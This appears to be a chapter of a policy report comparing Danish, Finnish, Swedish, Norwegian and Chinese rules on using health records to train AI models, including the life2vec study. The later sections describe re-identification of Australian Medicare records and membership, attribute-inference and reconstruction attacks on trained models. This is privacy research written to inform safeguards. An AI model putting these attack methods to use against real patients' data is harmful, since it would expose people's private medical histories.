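Section 10 of the Danish Data Protection Act lets researchers use sensitive data for studies "of significant importance to society" if they need the data for the study. PwC's *Global data protection law overview* calls section 10 the main legal basis for research in Denmark and says that researchers do not need consent. *The use of artificial intelligence by public authorities*, published by the Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, lists section 10 among the legal grounds for training AI.

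The Act also bars anyone from later using the data for anything except science or statistics, "even with the consent of the data subject", according to White & Case's *Data Privacy and Cybersecurity*. The University of Southern Denmark tells its staff in *Processing of personal data in research projects* (2022) that this rules out using the data for teaching, quality assurance or administration. A doctor could not look Anna up in a research dataset to plan her treatment, even if she asked.

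The ban does not cover anonymised results, so a hospital may use a model trained under section 10 to treat Danish patients if the model is anonymous. If the model has retained personal data, using it for treatment would probably break the ban.

Researchers must get Datatilsynet's authorisation before publishing sensitive personal data in a journal, as Aarhus University's *The scientific research purposes exemption* explains. Section 22 of the Act also removes people's rights to see their data, correct it or object to its use when researchers use it only for science or statistics.

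Danish law generally requires ethics approval for health research but exempts most studies that use only registries. A registry study needs an ethics committee's approval if it includes human tissue, or if it uses genetic or imaging data that might reveal a serious illness the person does not know about. Researchers who want hospital notes instead of registry entries need approval from an ethics committee or the regional authority.

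These rules made more sense when registry studies produced only averages. They require an ethics committee to review a study of a hundred blood samples, but not a model that estimates when each of two million people will die.

### Finland

Finland's 2019 Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data set up a single permit authority, Findata, so that researchers would no longer have to negotiate with each register separately. *A Finnish Model for the Secure and Effective Use of Data* (2019), published by Finland's public innovation fund, Sitra, describes the several years of work across the public sector that led to the plan.

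A project normally goes through these stages:

1. The researcher applies to Findata, listing the registers and the data needed.
2. Findata collects the data from their holders, links them and replaces identity numbers with codes.
3. The researcher works in an approved secure research environment.
4. The results can leave once Findata is satisfied that they are anonymous.

The permitted purposes include scientific research, statistics, teaching, official planning, and development and innovation. But as passed in 2019, the Act gave developers of commercial products only aggregate statistics unless their work counted as scientific research, so companies had a strong reason to describe their models as research.

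Findata receives about 300 applications a year, according to ICT&health's *Finnish success formula for secure data sharing in healthcare* (2025). *Secondary Use of Health Data* (Vilpponen, Piirainen and colleagues, 2024) presents the centralised system as a way to advance healthcare, but two of its four authors work at Findata. The system's requirement to use a secure environment can make some international studies and some product development nearly impossible.

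The Act has no separate rule for AI models, so a trained model has to meet the same test as a table or chart. By February 2023, Findata was already dealing with questions about whether a machine-learning model is anonymous. The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) interprets the Act strictly, as requiring AI systems built on health data to be anonymous.

Trained AI models are hard to make anonymous. FCAI's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* (2025) reports research from Helsinki and Kyoto that found trained models keep an imprint of their training data. Larger datasets reduce the problem, but the researchers concluded that eliminating it with more data would take impractically large datasets. Finland has only about 5.6 million people, which limits how many patients its developers can add.

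TEHDAS's *Draft guideline for data users on handling research outcomes* (2026), written for users of the European Health Data Space, treats researchers as data controllers for what they do inside the secure environment.

### Sweden

In Sweden, the Ethical Review Act of 2003 requires researchers who want to use sensitive personal data to get approval from the Swedish Ethical Review Authority, even if every participant has agreed. The authority weighs the risks against the scientific value and refuses if researchers could get the same result with less risk. The Act's rules on informing people and obtaining consent cover research that affects them physically or mentally, but not research that only processes data about them.

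Approval does not entitle the researcher to the records. The National Board of Health and Welfare holds the main health registers, and Statistics Sweden holds data on income and education. Each agency decides for itself under the secrecy law, and may release data for research only if it is clear that this will not harm the person concerned or their relatives. The agencies normally replace the identity numbers with codes, and Statistics Sweden gives researchers remote access to its data.

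Sweden reviews registry research more closely than Denmark does, because a committee examines every project that uses health data. But the committee judges a research plan, and a model can have uses that were not in the plan. A team that later wanted to train the same model for a different study would have to apply again.

### Norway

Norway's law is the most explicit about AI. Section 29 of the Health Personnel Act lets an authority lift health workers' duty of confidentiality for purposes including research and "development and use of clinical decision support tools", meaning software that advises health workers on treating patients. Norway's Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet) explains the section in *Taushetsplikt og opplysningsrett*, its commentary on the confidentiality rules.

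An applicant must show that the work is of substantial interest to society and describe how it will keep the data secure. The authority also considers the burden on patients and how hard it would be to ask for their consent. It must refuse the application if it has ethical or medical doubts. Medical research also needs approval from a regional ethics committee.

Three bodies make the decisions. The ethics committees decide on research, including AI tools developed in research projects. The health data service at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health decides on projects that link patient records with statutory registers. The Directorate decides on tools developed outside research. Anyone may apply, but not for purely commercial purposes.

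Permission can cover training a tool and continuing to use the training data after hospitals adopt it. It can also cover future records, so that the tool keeps learning. Permission should be limited in time, and developers should renew it as they learn more about the risks. Once the authority has approved a project, the hospital must hand over the records. England's GPs, who objected to Foresight as controllers of their patients' records, would have had much less influence under this rule.

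The Directorate advises that developers will often need a patient's sex but rarely the day and month of birth, and that they can group birth years into bands of five or ten. Following this advice would have made it much harder for the *Guardian*'s reporter to find the UK Biobank volunteer. According to the commentary, data count as anonymous when they could belong to four or five people or more. This is a weaker safeguard, because if all five have the same diagnosis, an outsider who knows the patient is among them learns it without knowing which record is the patient's.

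Norway's human rights institution, NIM, criticised the plan for decision-support tools at the consultation stage. The ministry had argued that it needed an exemption because the limits of confidentiality were unclear. In *Horingsvar Kunstig intelligens i helse og omsorgssektoren* (2020), NIM asked for a more thorough debate on the principles before the law changed. The government went ahead with a bill, and the exemption is now in section 29.

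### What life2vec learned from Danish lives

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues trained life2vec, the best-known Nordic registry model, inside Statistics Denmark (*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, 2024). They joined data from two registers for 2008 to 2015. The Labour Market Account records every taxable income, with details such as job type, industry, working hours and municipality. The National Patient Registry supplied diagnoses from hospital visits.

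The life2vec team kept only residents of Denmark aged 25 to 70 with at least 12 labour records in 2015, which left 3.25 million people. The six million usually mentioned in accounts of the model is the number of people the registers cover. According to the supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, the first stage of training ran for 30 rounds of 30,000 randomly chosen life histories, so it used at most 900,000 people's histories.

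A month's pay becomes a short string of tokens, for example one each for the banking industry, the town of Køge, an income band and the job of manager. A hospital visit becomes tokens for the diagnosis, the type of patient and the level of urgency. Each event also includes the person's age and the date. The vocabulary has 2,043 tokens, far fewer than Foresight's 40,000.

Delphi-2M learns by predicting the next event, whereas life2vec learned by predicting hidden tokens from the events before and after them. It was also trained to detect events whose contents had been swapped. From this training it learned the order of the 100 income bands, which it had received as arbitrary labels.

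The team trained the model further to predict who would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. They used data on 2.3 million people aged 35 to 65 and tested the model on 100,000 people it had not trained on. Some people had emigrated or disappeared from the registers, so the team corrected the test scores for unknown outcomes.

| Method | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|
| life2vec | 78.8% |
| An older type of neural network, same data | 77.8% |
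| life2vec, job and income data only | 76.4% |
| Logistic regression | 63.9% |
| Age and sex only | 55.5% |
| Predicting that everyone survives | 50% |

This kind of accuracy gives deaths and survivals equal weight, so predicting that everyone survives scores only 50 percent. The 79 percent figure is not the share of life2vec's predicted deaths that were correct. The published scores imply that the model identified about 69 percent of deaths and wrongly flagged about 12 percent of survivors. If 2 in 100 people in this age group died within four years, about eight of every nine people it flagged would survive.

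Life2vec improved on the older neural network by one percentage point. It improved on logistic regression by much more, but the logistic regression used only counts of each token over one year, so the comparison favours life2vec. The model was also noticeably less accurate for people born outside Denmark and for deaths later in the four years.

The team also tested how well life2vec predicted who would emigrate, and it scored 73.1 percent against 71.4 percent for the older network. Using personality questionnaires from 9,794 volunteers, they had it predict answers to ten questions about extraversion. It beat the older network by a statistically significant margin on four of the ten.

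A high income or a managerial job pushed the model towards predicting survival, while being male, being a skilled worker or having a psychiatric diagnosis pushed it towards predicting death. These population patterns do not show causes, but employers or insurers could use them against whole groups of people.

### What the team withheld

The code for life2vec is public, but the trained model, its predictions and the experiment logs are available only under Statistics Denmark's research scheme. The model's licence reads "Not for public use or distribution". The model is intended for academics based in Denmark and staff at Statistics Denmark.

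Savcisens and colleagues say that Danish data protection rules prevent them from publishing the records. The researchers prohibit using the model for profiling or automated decisions about individuals, and prohibit extracting individual data that it "may" have memorized. They report tests of accuracy, stability and differences between groups but do not report a memorization audit, so keeping the model inside Statistics Denmark was sensible.

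The life2vec team also wants the model audited for fairness before anyone uses it to inform public policy. Tina Eliassi-Rad, a member of the team, goes further in the Santa Fe Institute's *Predicting human lives via sequences of life events*. She says tools like life2vec should not make predictions about real people but could help show how policies and rules affect them.

The written output got less protection than the model. The supplement shows a small part of one person's life history, including a period of sick leave and work in manufacturing, next to the model's estimate that the person had a 23 percent chance of dying. The extract has no name and probably could not identify anyone, but it comes from an individual's record and is the kind of material that people who check results in secure environments are trained to look for.

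### Newer models

Work since life2vec has tended to reuse existing models. Delphi-2M, for example, was trained on data from British volunteers and only tested on Danish records, so the finished model contained no information from them.

*LifeSentence* (2026) applies life2vec's approach to about 65,000 people from long-running panel surveys, about one-fifteenth as many as life2vec used. It starts from a language model instead of training from scratch, and beat traditional methods across 18 types of task. Researchers can also give it requests in ordinary language, for example to generate all of a person's events until retirement.

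This matters for consent because panel members choose to take part in a survey, while people in a register do not. If a few tens of thousands of volunteers are enough, it is harder to argue that researchers need data on everyone. However, the comparison was with traditional methods, not with life2vec on the same data. Surveys also include too few people with any given rare disease to replace a national register.

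### Trust and the right to refuse

Defenders of the Nordic system are largely right that complete data prevent the distortions caused by requiring consent, but the registers still miss some people. Savcisens and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on people who lack a salary or stay away from doctors. They also excluded anyone with too few labour records.

Completeness is also a poor reason for denying people a choice, since opt-outs elsewhere remove only a small share of records. The four countries offer few ways to refuse:

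| Country | What people can refuse |
|---|---|
| Denmark | Research on tissue that hospitals have stored, but not research on registers |
| Finland | Use of their data, for reasons specific to them, unless the research is necessary for a public-interest task |
| Sweden | Inclusion in the quality registers that clinics run for particular diseases, but not in the statutory registers |
| Norway | Section 29 gives no right to refuse, although nearby sections let patients stop doctors sharing their records for another patient's care |

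The other common defence of research without consent is public trust. ICT&health credits Finland's success partly to people's trust in their government. It also describes the data as anonymised and impossible to trace to individuals, but researchers with a Findata permit normally work on coded records of individual people. Trust based on that description is therefore misinformed.

Norway and Denmark also have different rules on informing patients. Norway's Directorate says that lifting confidentiality does not remove the duty to inform them. Danish researchers have more room. Under Aarhus University's *Scientific research purposes*, they should consider whether they can meet the duty. A Dane could therefore be in dozens of studies without receiving a letter about any of them. A low number of complaints would be weak evidence of what people would choose if asked.

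Denmark has also had serious failures. In 2014 journalists revealed that a national database of GP records had collected far more diagnoses than its permission covered, and the authorities later had it deleted. In 2015 a health agency posted two unencrypted discs with health data on more than five million people to Statistics Denmark, but the post delivered them to a Chinese visa office in Copenhagen, where an employee opened the envelope by mistake and passed it on. Both failures happened outside the secure systems that defenders of registry research describe, but the discs held the same kind of data and were on their way to the same statistics office.

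The best argument for the Danish system is its ban on second uses, because people lose less by not being asked if nobody may use the results to decide their treatment, benefits or insurance. Parliament wrote that ban into the Act. Iceland's Supreme Court found that kind of protection missing from Iceland's database law. The limits on life2vec are less secure because they depend largely on Statistics Denmark's rules and the researchers' own terms.

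From 2029 the European Health Data Space will give people in Denmark, Finland and Sweden a right to opt out, although national laws may override it. This right would fill the largest gap in the Danish rules. But withdrawing only health records might not stop a model like life2vec from making predictions about someone, because the model predicted early death almost as well without hospital data.

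## Chinese rules on consent, genetic data and health data platforms

Unlike the Nordic countries, China has no exception for research in its main privacy law. A Chinese hospital that wants to train a model on its patients' records should normally ask each of them for consent, and other rules limit who may collect genetic data or share it with foreigners. But the Chinese government regards health data as a national resource and is building systems to supply it to companies.

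### The Personal Information Protection Law

The Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021. Creemers and Webster (2021), in *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, translate its term for a controller as "personal information handler". The law covers anyone who processes personal data inside China, which could include the people who advertised UK Biobank data on Alibaba's marketplace.

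Article 28 lists medical information as sensitive, along with biometric and financial data and all data about children under 14. An organisation may use sensitive data only for a specific purpose, when it needs them, and under strict protection. Article 29 also requires the person's separate consent. Regulations on network data that took effect in January 2025 define separate consent as a specific and explicit agreement to one use, so a line in a general admission form should not be enough. A hospital must explain why it needs the data and how the use could affect the patient. It may not turn away a patient who refuses, unless it needs the data to provide the care.

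Article 13 lists seven grounds for using personal data:

| Ground | Could a hospital or developer use it to train a model? |
|---|---|
| Consent | Yes, with separate consent for health data |
| A contract with the person, or managing staff | Hardly, because treating a patient does not require a model |
| A statutory duty | Only if a law gives the organisation a duty that covers the work |
| A public health emergency, or an urgent threat to life or property | Only for work on the emergency |
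| News reporting in the public interest | No |
| Data that are already lawfully public | Rarely, because health records are not |
| Other circumstances in laws or administrative regulations | Only if such a law exists |

The last ground allows for a research exception, but only the national legislature or the State Council, China's cabinet, can create one. Ministries wrote the rules on ethics review, which rank lower and so cannot create the exception.

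Chinese law differs most from European law when the purpose of using data changes, because it has no presumption in favour of research like the GDPR's. Under Article 14 of the Chinese law, an organisation that relies on consent must ask again whenever the purpose changes. If Anna were a patient in Shanghai, her hospital would need her consent again before using her angina diagnosis to train a model.

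Lawyers can read the law in two ways when an organisation does not rely on consent. Article 13 makes consent unnecessary under the other six grounds, but Article 29 requires separate consent for sensitive data and lists no exceptions. The civil law scholar Wang Liming (2022), in *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题*, describes a specific purpose plus separate consent as the rule for all sensitive data. On the looser reading, Article 29 applies only when consent is the ground. This reading fits emergencies better, because an unconscious patient cannot give separate consent. It also gives health authorities much more freedom, because they can rely on their statutory duties.

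In China, patients can withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. Close relatives can ask to see, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise. Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir had to go to Iceland's Supreme Court to seek a similar right.

### When data count as anonymised

The law covers de-identified data but not anonymised data. Article 73 defines anonymisation as processing that makes it "impossible to distinguish specific natural persons and impossible to restore" the data.

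Read literally, the Chinese test is stricter than Europe's, which covers only the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. A dated list of Anna's diagnoses would fail the Chinese test, because a cousin could recognise her from it. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) go further in *New requirements and key points for review for research related to health information data*. They argue that anonymisation and de-identification no longer protect people effectively, because researchers can combine datasets.

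Hospitals still have a strong incentive to call their data anonymised, because anonymised data falls outside the privacy law and is exempt from a consent rule in the Civil Code. The law firm Guantao explains that Article 1038 of the Code bars organisations from passing on personal data without consent, unless the data cannot identify anyone and cannot be restored to a form that does.

### Ethics review since 2023

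In February 2023, China's National Health Commission and three other government bodies issued measures on the ethics review of life science and medical research. They cover research on health records as well as on patients themselves. Researchers must show where their data came from, and a committee of at least seven people, including some from outside the institution, must review the study. The committee checks approved studies at least once a year.

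According to *Reflection and Practice on Exemption from Ethical Review* (2023), these were the first Chinese rules to exempt some studies from review. To qualify, a study must not harm anyone or involve sensitive personal information or commercial interests. It must also use one of these sources:

- lawfully obtained public data, or observations of public behaviour
- anonymised data
- existing biological samples, within the terms of the original consent
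- cell lines from a biobank, within the terms of the donor's permission

Research using a hospital's de-identified records would not be exempt from review, because health data are sensitive. A company's model would not be exempt either, because of the commercial interest. Low-risk studies still need a review, but two or more committee members can do a faster one.

Consent has fewer exceptions. The measures require signed consent before research begins, and the form must explain whether researchers will share or reuse the data. Researchers must ask again if the study's content changes substantially, if its risks rise substantially, or if a participant gains greater legal capacity, as a child does when growing up. Only psychologists may delay consent, and only when asking first would distort people's answers.

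The previous rules, from 2016, let an ethics committee waive the signed consent form if researchers could no longer find the person and the project involved neither privacy nor commercial interests, or if a donor had already agreed to all medical research. The 2023 measures contain no such waiver, but they do not repeal the 2016 rules, so a committee that still grants waivers can cite those. Chinese hospital studies of old records still commonly report waivers. Even the 2016 rules suit a large training set poorly, because a hospital can find most of its recent patients.

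Chen and colleagues describe Chinese rules as opt-in and call the informed opt-out a new idea that needs more study. For routine clinical data, they suggest combining the opt-out with broad consent. They warn about consent that exists only on paper, citing the Havasupai, a Native American people who began giving blood to Arizona State University for diabetes research in 1990. Researchers later used the blood to study mental illness and the tribe's origins, and their findings contradicted the tribe's beliefs.

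Separate measures on science and technology ethics, also from 2023, apply to companies. They require a company working on AI or medicine to set up an ethics committee if its research involves sensitive areas. This partly fills a gap left by the medical measures, which mainly cover hospitals, universities and research institutes.

### How records reach model developers

Under the privacy law, a hospital may hire a company to process records on its behalf. Patients need not give separate consent to the handover, but the company must keep to the agreed purpose, return or delete the data if the contract ends early, and not subcontract without permission. If the company instead decides for itself what to do with the data, the hospital must tell patients the company's name and purpose and get their separate consent. A company that builds a model for one hospital could count as a contractor, but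 one that keeps the model and sells it elsewhere looks more like an independent user.

Either way, the ethics measures require the hospital to understand the whole project, put it through ethics review, set out in a contract how the company may use the data, and supervise what happens to them afterwards.

Developers may also get access to health records through public bodies. Health commissions, the government's health departments, run national, provincial and local platforms that gather records from hospitals and clinics. They can do this under their statutory duties, and must inform people unless doing so would obstruct those duties. The duties clearly include running a health service, but may not include training a company's model.

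A policy called authorised operation gives companies a more direct route to public data. A government body selects an operator, which turns the data into products for others to buy. In December 2022, the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council issued a policy encouraging public bodies to supply this data in the form of models and other services, without moving the raw records. The slogan is "usable but not visible". National rules on choosing and supervising operators took effect in March 2025.

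Trusted data spaces, a newer arrangement, let organisations keep their own data and use shared software to control who may use it and for what. In November 2024 the National Data Administration, which is in charge of data policy, published a plan to create more than 100 of these spaces by 2028. Several hospitals could use one to train a model together without pooling their records.

These systems resemble secure research environments and reduce the risk of someone copying the records, but they do not provide a legal basis for using the records. Making data "usable but not visible" addresses a patient's worry that strangers will read her file, but not an objection to the purpose for which it is used. The policy also treats trained models as safe to release, although a model can retain details of the people whose records it was trained on.

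### A model trained in Guangzhou

In 2019 Liang, Tsui and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* a system that diagnoses childhood illnesses. They trained it on records of about 1.36 million outpatient visits by some 567,000 children to the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center between January 2016 and July 2017. The hospital worked with Yitu, a Chinese AI company, and with researchers in California. Software turned doctors' notes into structured findings, such as a fever or a cough, and a second model used these to predict the diagnosis. On a combined measure of missed and false diagnoses, the system did better than two groups of junior doctors and worse than three groups of more senior ones.

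The team reported that ethics committees had approved the study, participants had consented at their first hospital visit, and the hospital had removed identifying details. The institutions also signed a data use agreement. The researchers therefore relied on consent rather than a waiver, but parents gave that consent when they brought in a sick child, and the published statement does not show whether anyone mentioned AI or a company to them.

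China's privacy law did not yet exist when this work was done. Today, a hospital doing the same work would need a parent's separate consent for each child under 14 and would have to explain why it needed the data. If the company used the records for its own purposes, the hospital would also have to name the company. Half the children were younger than about two and a half, so a long-running project would have to ask many of them for consent again as they grew up. A general signature at reception would be hard to defend under these rules.

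### Genetic data

China regulates human genetic resources separately, as a matter of national security. The term covers cells, tissue and blood that contain human genes, and the genetic information derived from them. The National Health Commission took over regulation from the science ministry on 1 May 2024, according to the law firm Han Kun. The state news agency Xinhua reported that the Commission published revised rules on 11 November 2026, effective the same day.

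Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) reports that foreign people and organisations may not collect or store Chinese genetic resources in China, or send them abroad. They may use these resources for research only with a Chinese partner and the Commission's approval of the project. The Commission must also approve any export of samples. Donors must give informed consent beforehand.

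The draft that the Commission published in May 2026 shows how approval would work, though the final text may differ:

1. The foreign and Chinese partners apply together, with the research plan, consent form and an agreement on sharing the benefits.
2. Ethics committees in both countries approve the study, or the foreign partner accepts the Chinese committee's decision.
3. The Commission decides within 20 working days, which it can extend by 10, not counting time for technical assessment.
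4. Chinese researchers take part throughout, and the Chinese side gets full access to the data and a backup copy.
5. The partners report to the Commission within six months of the end of the approval period.

A Chinese organisation that gives genetic information to foreigners outside an approved project would first have to report this to the Commission and hand over a backup of the data. To publish a paper, it could submit the data to the national bioinformatics centre instead.

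Most health-record models fall outside these rules. The 2023 version excluded clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data. The May draft would exclude only "purely" clinical data and would cover disease information linked to genetic sequences. Under that wording, Anna's row of diagnosis codes would be a genetic resource only if it were attached to her genome. A developer who combined the two, as some have for newer models, would need to follow both the genetic rules and those for clinical records. Under the privacy law, anyone exporting clinical records from China must also normally pass a security assessment, obtain certification or sign a standard contract, and get separate consent from each person.

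The draft would also relax some controls. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, note that a Chinese institution would need approval to collect samples for a large population study only if it covered more than 10,000 people, up from 3,000 in the 2023 rules and 500 in 2019. The draft would count an organisation as foreign only if foreigners held at least half of it, whereas under the 2023 rules their influence through contracts or vetoes could also count. They add that the draft does not define the transfer of genetic information abroad. It is therefore unclear whether a foreign researcher viewing data on a Chinese server would count as a transfer, which matters for any secure environment that admits foreigners.

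In May 2026 the science ministry also issued ethical guidelines for research on genetic data. The guidelines aim to protect related groups as well as participants, according to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines to regulate human genetic data research* (2026).

### China Kadoorie Biobank

The China Kadoorie Biobank is the closest Chinese equivalent of UK Biobank. Oxford University and Chinese partners recruited about 512,000 adults aged 30 to 79 in ten areas of China between 2004 and 2008. The volunteers answered questions, had physical measurements taken and gave blood. Researchers have since followed them through death and disease registers and health insurance records.

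All the volunteers gave written consent to access to their medical records and to the storage of their blood for unspecified future medical research. This is broad consent, with the same weakness as UK Biobank's, but the volunteers knew they were joining a research project, unlike the parents in Guangzhou, who had come for treatment.

Outside researchers can apply for much of the biobank's data, including questionnaire answers and records of later illnesses. China's rules make genetic data harder to get, so outside researchers usually have to work with the biobank's scientists to use them. A foreign laboratory needs the state's approval to use participants' genetic data, even if the participants consent. The restriction lowers one risk that UK Biobank accepted when it sent copies of its data to thousands of projects, though approved applicants can still receive medical histories.

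### Penalties and court decisions

The best-known penalties concern data and samples that left the country. In 2015 the science ministry found that Huashan Hospital in Shanghai and a subsidiary of the Chinese gene-sequencing company BGI had worked with Oxford University on a study without approval, and that the subsidiary had sent some genetic data abroad over the internet. The ministry ordered both to stop the study, destroy the samples and data still in China, and suspend international work on genetic resources until they had corrected the problems. It published the decisions in 2018.

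Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026) reports that in 2025 customs officers in Guangzhou broke up a ring that had smuggled out more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women. The ring operated in 23 provincial-level regions and took in more than 30 million yuan, about $4.5 million.

Courts have enforced separate consent outside health care. In 2023 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against the hotel group Accor, which had sent a guest's details abroad for marketing. The court allowed the company to send the data it needed for the booking, but required separate consent for the rest. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that shares records with an AI developer, because training a model isn't necessary for treating the patient.

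In such a case, the privacy law requires an organisation that harms someone to pay compensation unless it proves that it was not at fault, and it allows public prosecutors to sue on behalf of many people. Regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its annual revenue for serious violations.

### Whom the controls protect

Supporters of state control can argue that individual patients are badly placed to protect themselves. A pregnant woman who gives blood for a test cannot tell whether someone will ship it abroad, but customs officers can stop the shipment. She also cannot negotiate with a foreign drug company over who profits from the research, but a ministry can insist that Chinese scientists share the results. The consent form the Havasupai signed did not prevent the research they objected to, but an official who checked each new purpose might have.

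Critics can point out that approval under the genetic rules depends mainly on the number of people, the rarity of their genes and whether foreigners are involved, and only partly on the risk to donors. A Chinese company could train a model on millions of clinical records without any approval under these rules, while a foreign university would need permission to study a few dozen blood samples. The first article of the May draft lists its aims as protecting and using genetic resources, public health, national security and the public interest, while donors' rights come in the seventh. The women in the study that BGI and Huashan Hospital carried out with Oxford had given written consent, but the ministry still ordered the data destroyed because the study lacked its approval.

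The critics have the better case on genetic data, though the rules also protect donors by requiring applications to include a consent form and an ethics approval. The privacy law, by contrast, names individual rights as its first aim, and its consent rules are stricter on paper than Europe's. Penalties for exporting samples are weak evidence that those consent rules protect patients inside China. A penalty against a Chinese hospital or company for training a model on patients' records without consent would be much better evidence.

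Government bodies also face weaker penalties than companies. If a health commission misuses records, its superiors or the regulator can order it to correct the problem and discipline the officials responsible, but the law's large fines apply only to other organisations. This difference will matter more as more records reach developers through authorised operation, because a government body will often decide whether to supply them.

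## How a trained model can reveal who is in its data

Finland lets a trained model leave its secure environment only if the model is anonymous, while China's data policy treats models as a safe substitute for the records they were trained on. Which approach is sounder depends on what an outsider can learn from a model. Attacks on models are much like attacks on ordinary files of records, because both usually start from something the outsider already knows about a person.

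### How a few facts pick out one row

Suppose a file holds the coded medical histories of a million people, without names. Anna's cousin knows that Anna is in it, and also knows her sex, her year of birth and three of her illnesses. The shares below are invented but realistic.

| What the cousin knows | Share of the remaining rows that fit | Other people's rows left |
|---|---|---|
| A woman born in 1958 | 6 in 1,000 | 6,000 |
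| Has asthma | 1 in 10 | 600 |
| Diabetes diagnosed at 56 | 1 in 100 | 6 |
| Angina diagnosed at 61 | 1 in 100 | 0.06 |

The expected number of other people who match all these details is only 0.06, so a single matching row is almost certainly Anna's. Diabetes makes angina more likely, so the angina share may be too low, but even at 5 in 100 the expected number of other matches is 0.3. The cousin can then read the rest of the row, including any illness Anna never mentioned.

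One more fact can also make a likely match nearly certain. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by comparing de-identified data with an electoral roll. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) calculate in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* that Weld's postcode, date of birth and sex gave her a 77 percent chance of having the right man. If the records had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8 percent.

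### Australia's Medicare sample

On 1 August 2016 Australia's Department of Health published online the medical billing records of a tenth of the population, going back to 1984. The department had replaced patients' numbers with codes, given only their year of birth and broad region, deleted very rare items and shifted each patient's dates by up to two weeks. People downloaded the file about 1,500 times in a month. The department removed it on 8 September, when three researchers at the University of Melbourne reported that they could reverse the coding of doctors' numbers.

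Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Health Data in an Open World*, then showed that they could find patients without breaking any encryption. Teague first looked for herself. The file had 17,310 women born the same year as her. Of these, 59 had given birth in the same two years as she did, and 23 of those lived in her state. When she added her children's exact birthdays, allowing for the shifted dates, none matched. She was not in the sample, but she would have been easy to find if she had been.

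UK Biobank has told its participants that someone would need specific, matching information from another source to identify them. The Melbourne team found such information about public figures on Wikipedia and in news stories about their children, operations and sports injuries. Their 43 searches produced seven unique matches, and they thought three or four of these were probably right. They also found a false match. A man in the file seemed to be a senator who had had tuberculosis, but national statistics showed four tests for the disease among people of his age in his state at that time.

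More than 55,000 mothers in the sample were unique by their own year of birth and the dates when they gave birth. Shifting the dates further, by up to 90 days, would have ruined many studies of pregnancy and still left over 9,000 of these mothers unique. A health insurer could have searched on a much larger scale than the researchers, matching many of its customers to their records by adding up their claims. Of the 2.1 million patients with records in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a yearly total of medical benefits that nobody else in the sample had.

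Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, decided that the department had broken the law on doctors' data but that patients were not "reasonably identifiable" (OAIC, 2018). It reasoned that a patient could be found only if they had unusual features or the searcher knew their history in great detail. Even then, a match would be hard to confirm because the person might be among the 90 percent outside the sample. The Melbourne team rejected this in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), writing that they had re-identified several patients with confidence.

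Several of the seven matches were doubtful, as the regulator said, but largely because the data were only a 10 percent sample, whereas a national register covers the whole population. Culnane and colleagues estimated that the same searches across the whole population would have given 30 or 40 very confident matches. The regulator's point about unusual features is also weak, since having two children on particular dates is not unusual.

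### Three kinds of leak

A trained model has no rows to search, but an outsider may still learn about the people in its training data in three ways.

| Leak | What the outsider learns | What the outsider must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | That Anna's record was in the training data | Her record or much of it, access to the model and, for the best attacks, similar data or models |
| Hidden attribute | One missing fact about her, such as an HIV diagnosis | Other parts of her record and access to the model |
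| Reconstruction | All or much of a training record | Access to the model, and facts about Anna to show that the record is hers |

Membership attacks predate models trained on health records. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) traces them to a study by Homer and colleagues, who showed that an attacker with a person's genome could use the summary statistics from a genetic study to tell whether that person had taken part. Early attacks on trained models worked only if the model had overfitted, meaning it did much better on its training data than on new data.

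An outsider needs Anna's record to run a membership attack, which limits these attacks, but people do steal medical records. Part of a record can also be enough, though the result is usually weaker. In *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed 40 percent of each record and reached an average AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. Their attacker could inspect the model's parameters, which most users cannot do.

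To find a hidden attribute, the outsider fills the gap in Anna's record with each possible value, queries the model each time, and keeps the value that best fits the model's answers. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, point out that statisticians have long used a similar method, called imputation, to fill gaps in surveys without attacking a model. To compare the two on data about Texas hospital patients, they used each method to pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows the percentage who were.

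| Similar records the attacker had | Imputation, without the model | Querying the model | Inspecting its parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

The model barely helped an attacker with plenty of data to guess people's ethnicity, but it helped one with little data a lot, because it had learned how ethnicity relates to other details. Jayaraman and Evans found that these guesses worked as well on people outside the training data as on people in it. Opting out stops a model from memorizing Anna's record, but anyone who knows enough about her can still use the model to guess what she has not told them. Extracting memorized details and guessing from general patterns both become easier when the attacker already has more of her record. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025, *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation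 Models*) found that a generative health-record model revealed little from age and sex alone, and more when they supplied more of a patient's history.

Reconstruction has worked best on models that generate text or images. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how language models and image generators can reproduce training examples when prompted repeatedly. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attacker who tries to recover specific training data with a limited number of prompts. An attacker could give a health-record model the start of a patient's history and have it generate the rest many times.

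The outsider would then have to work out which histories were real. High blood pressure followed by heart disease is too common to show that a generated history matches a real record, so the outsider would look for unusual sequences and use a membership test to pick out those that probably came from the training data. Identifying the person behind one of them would take the same kind of matching that Culnane and colleagues did.

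### Measuring the risk for each patient

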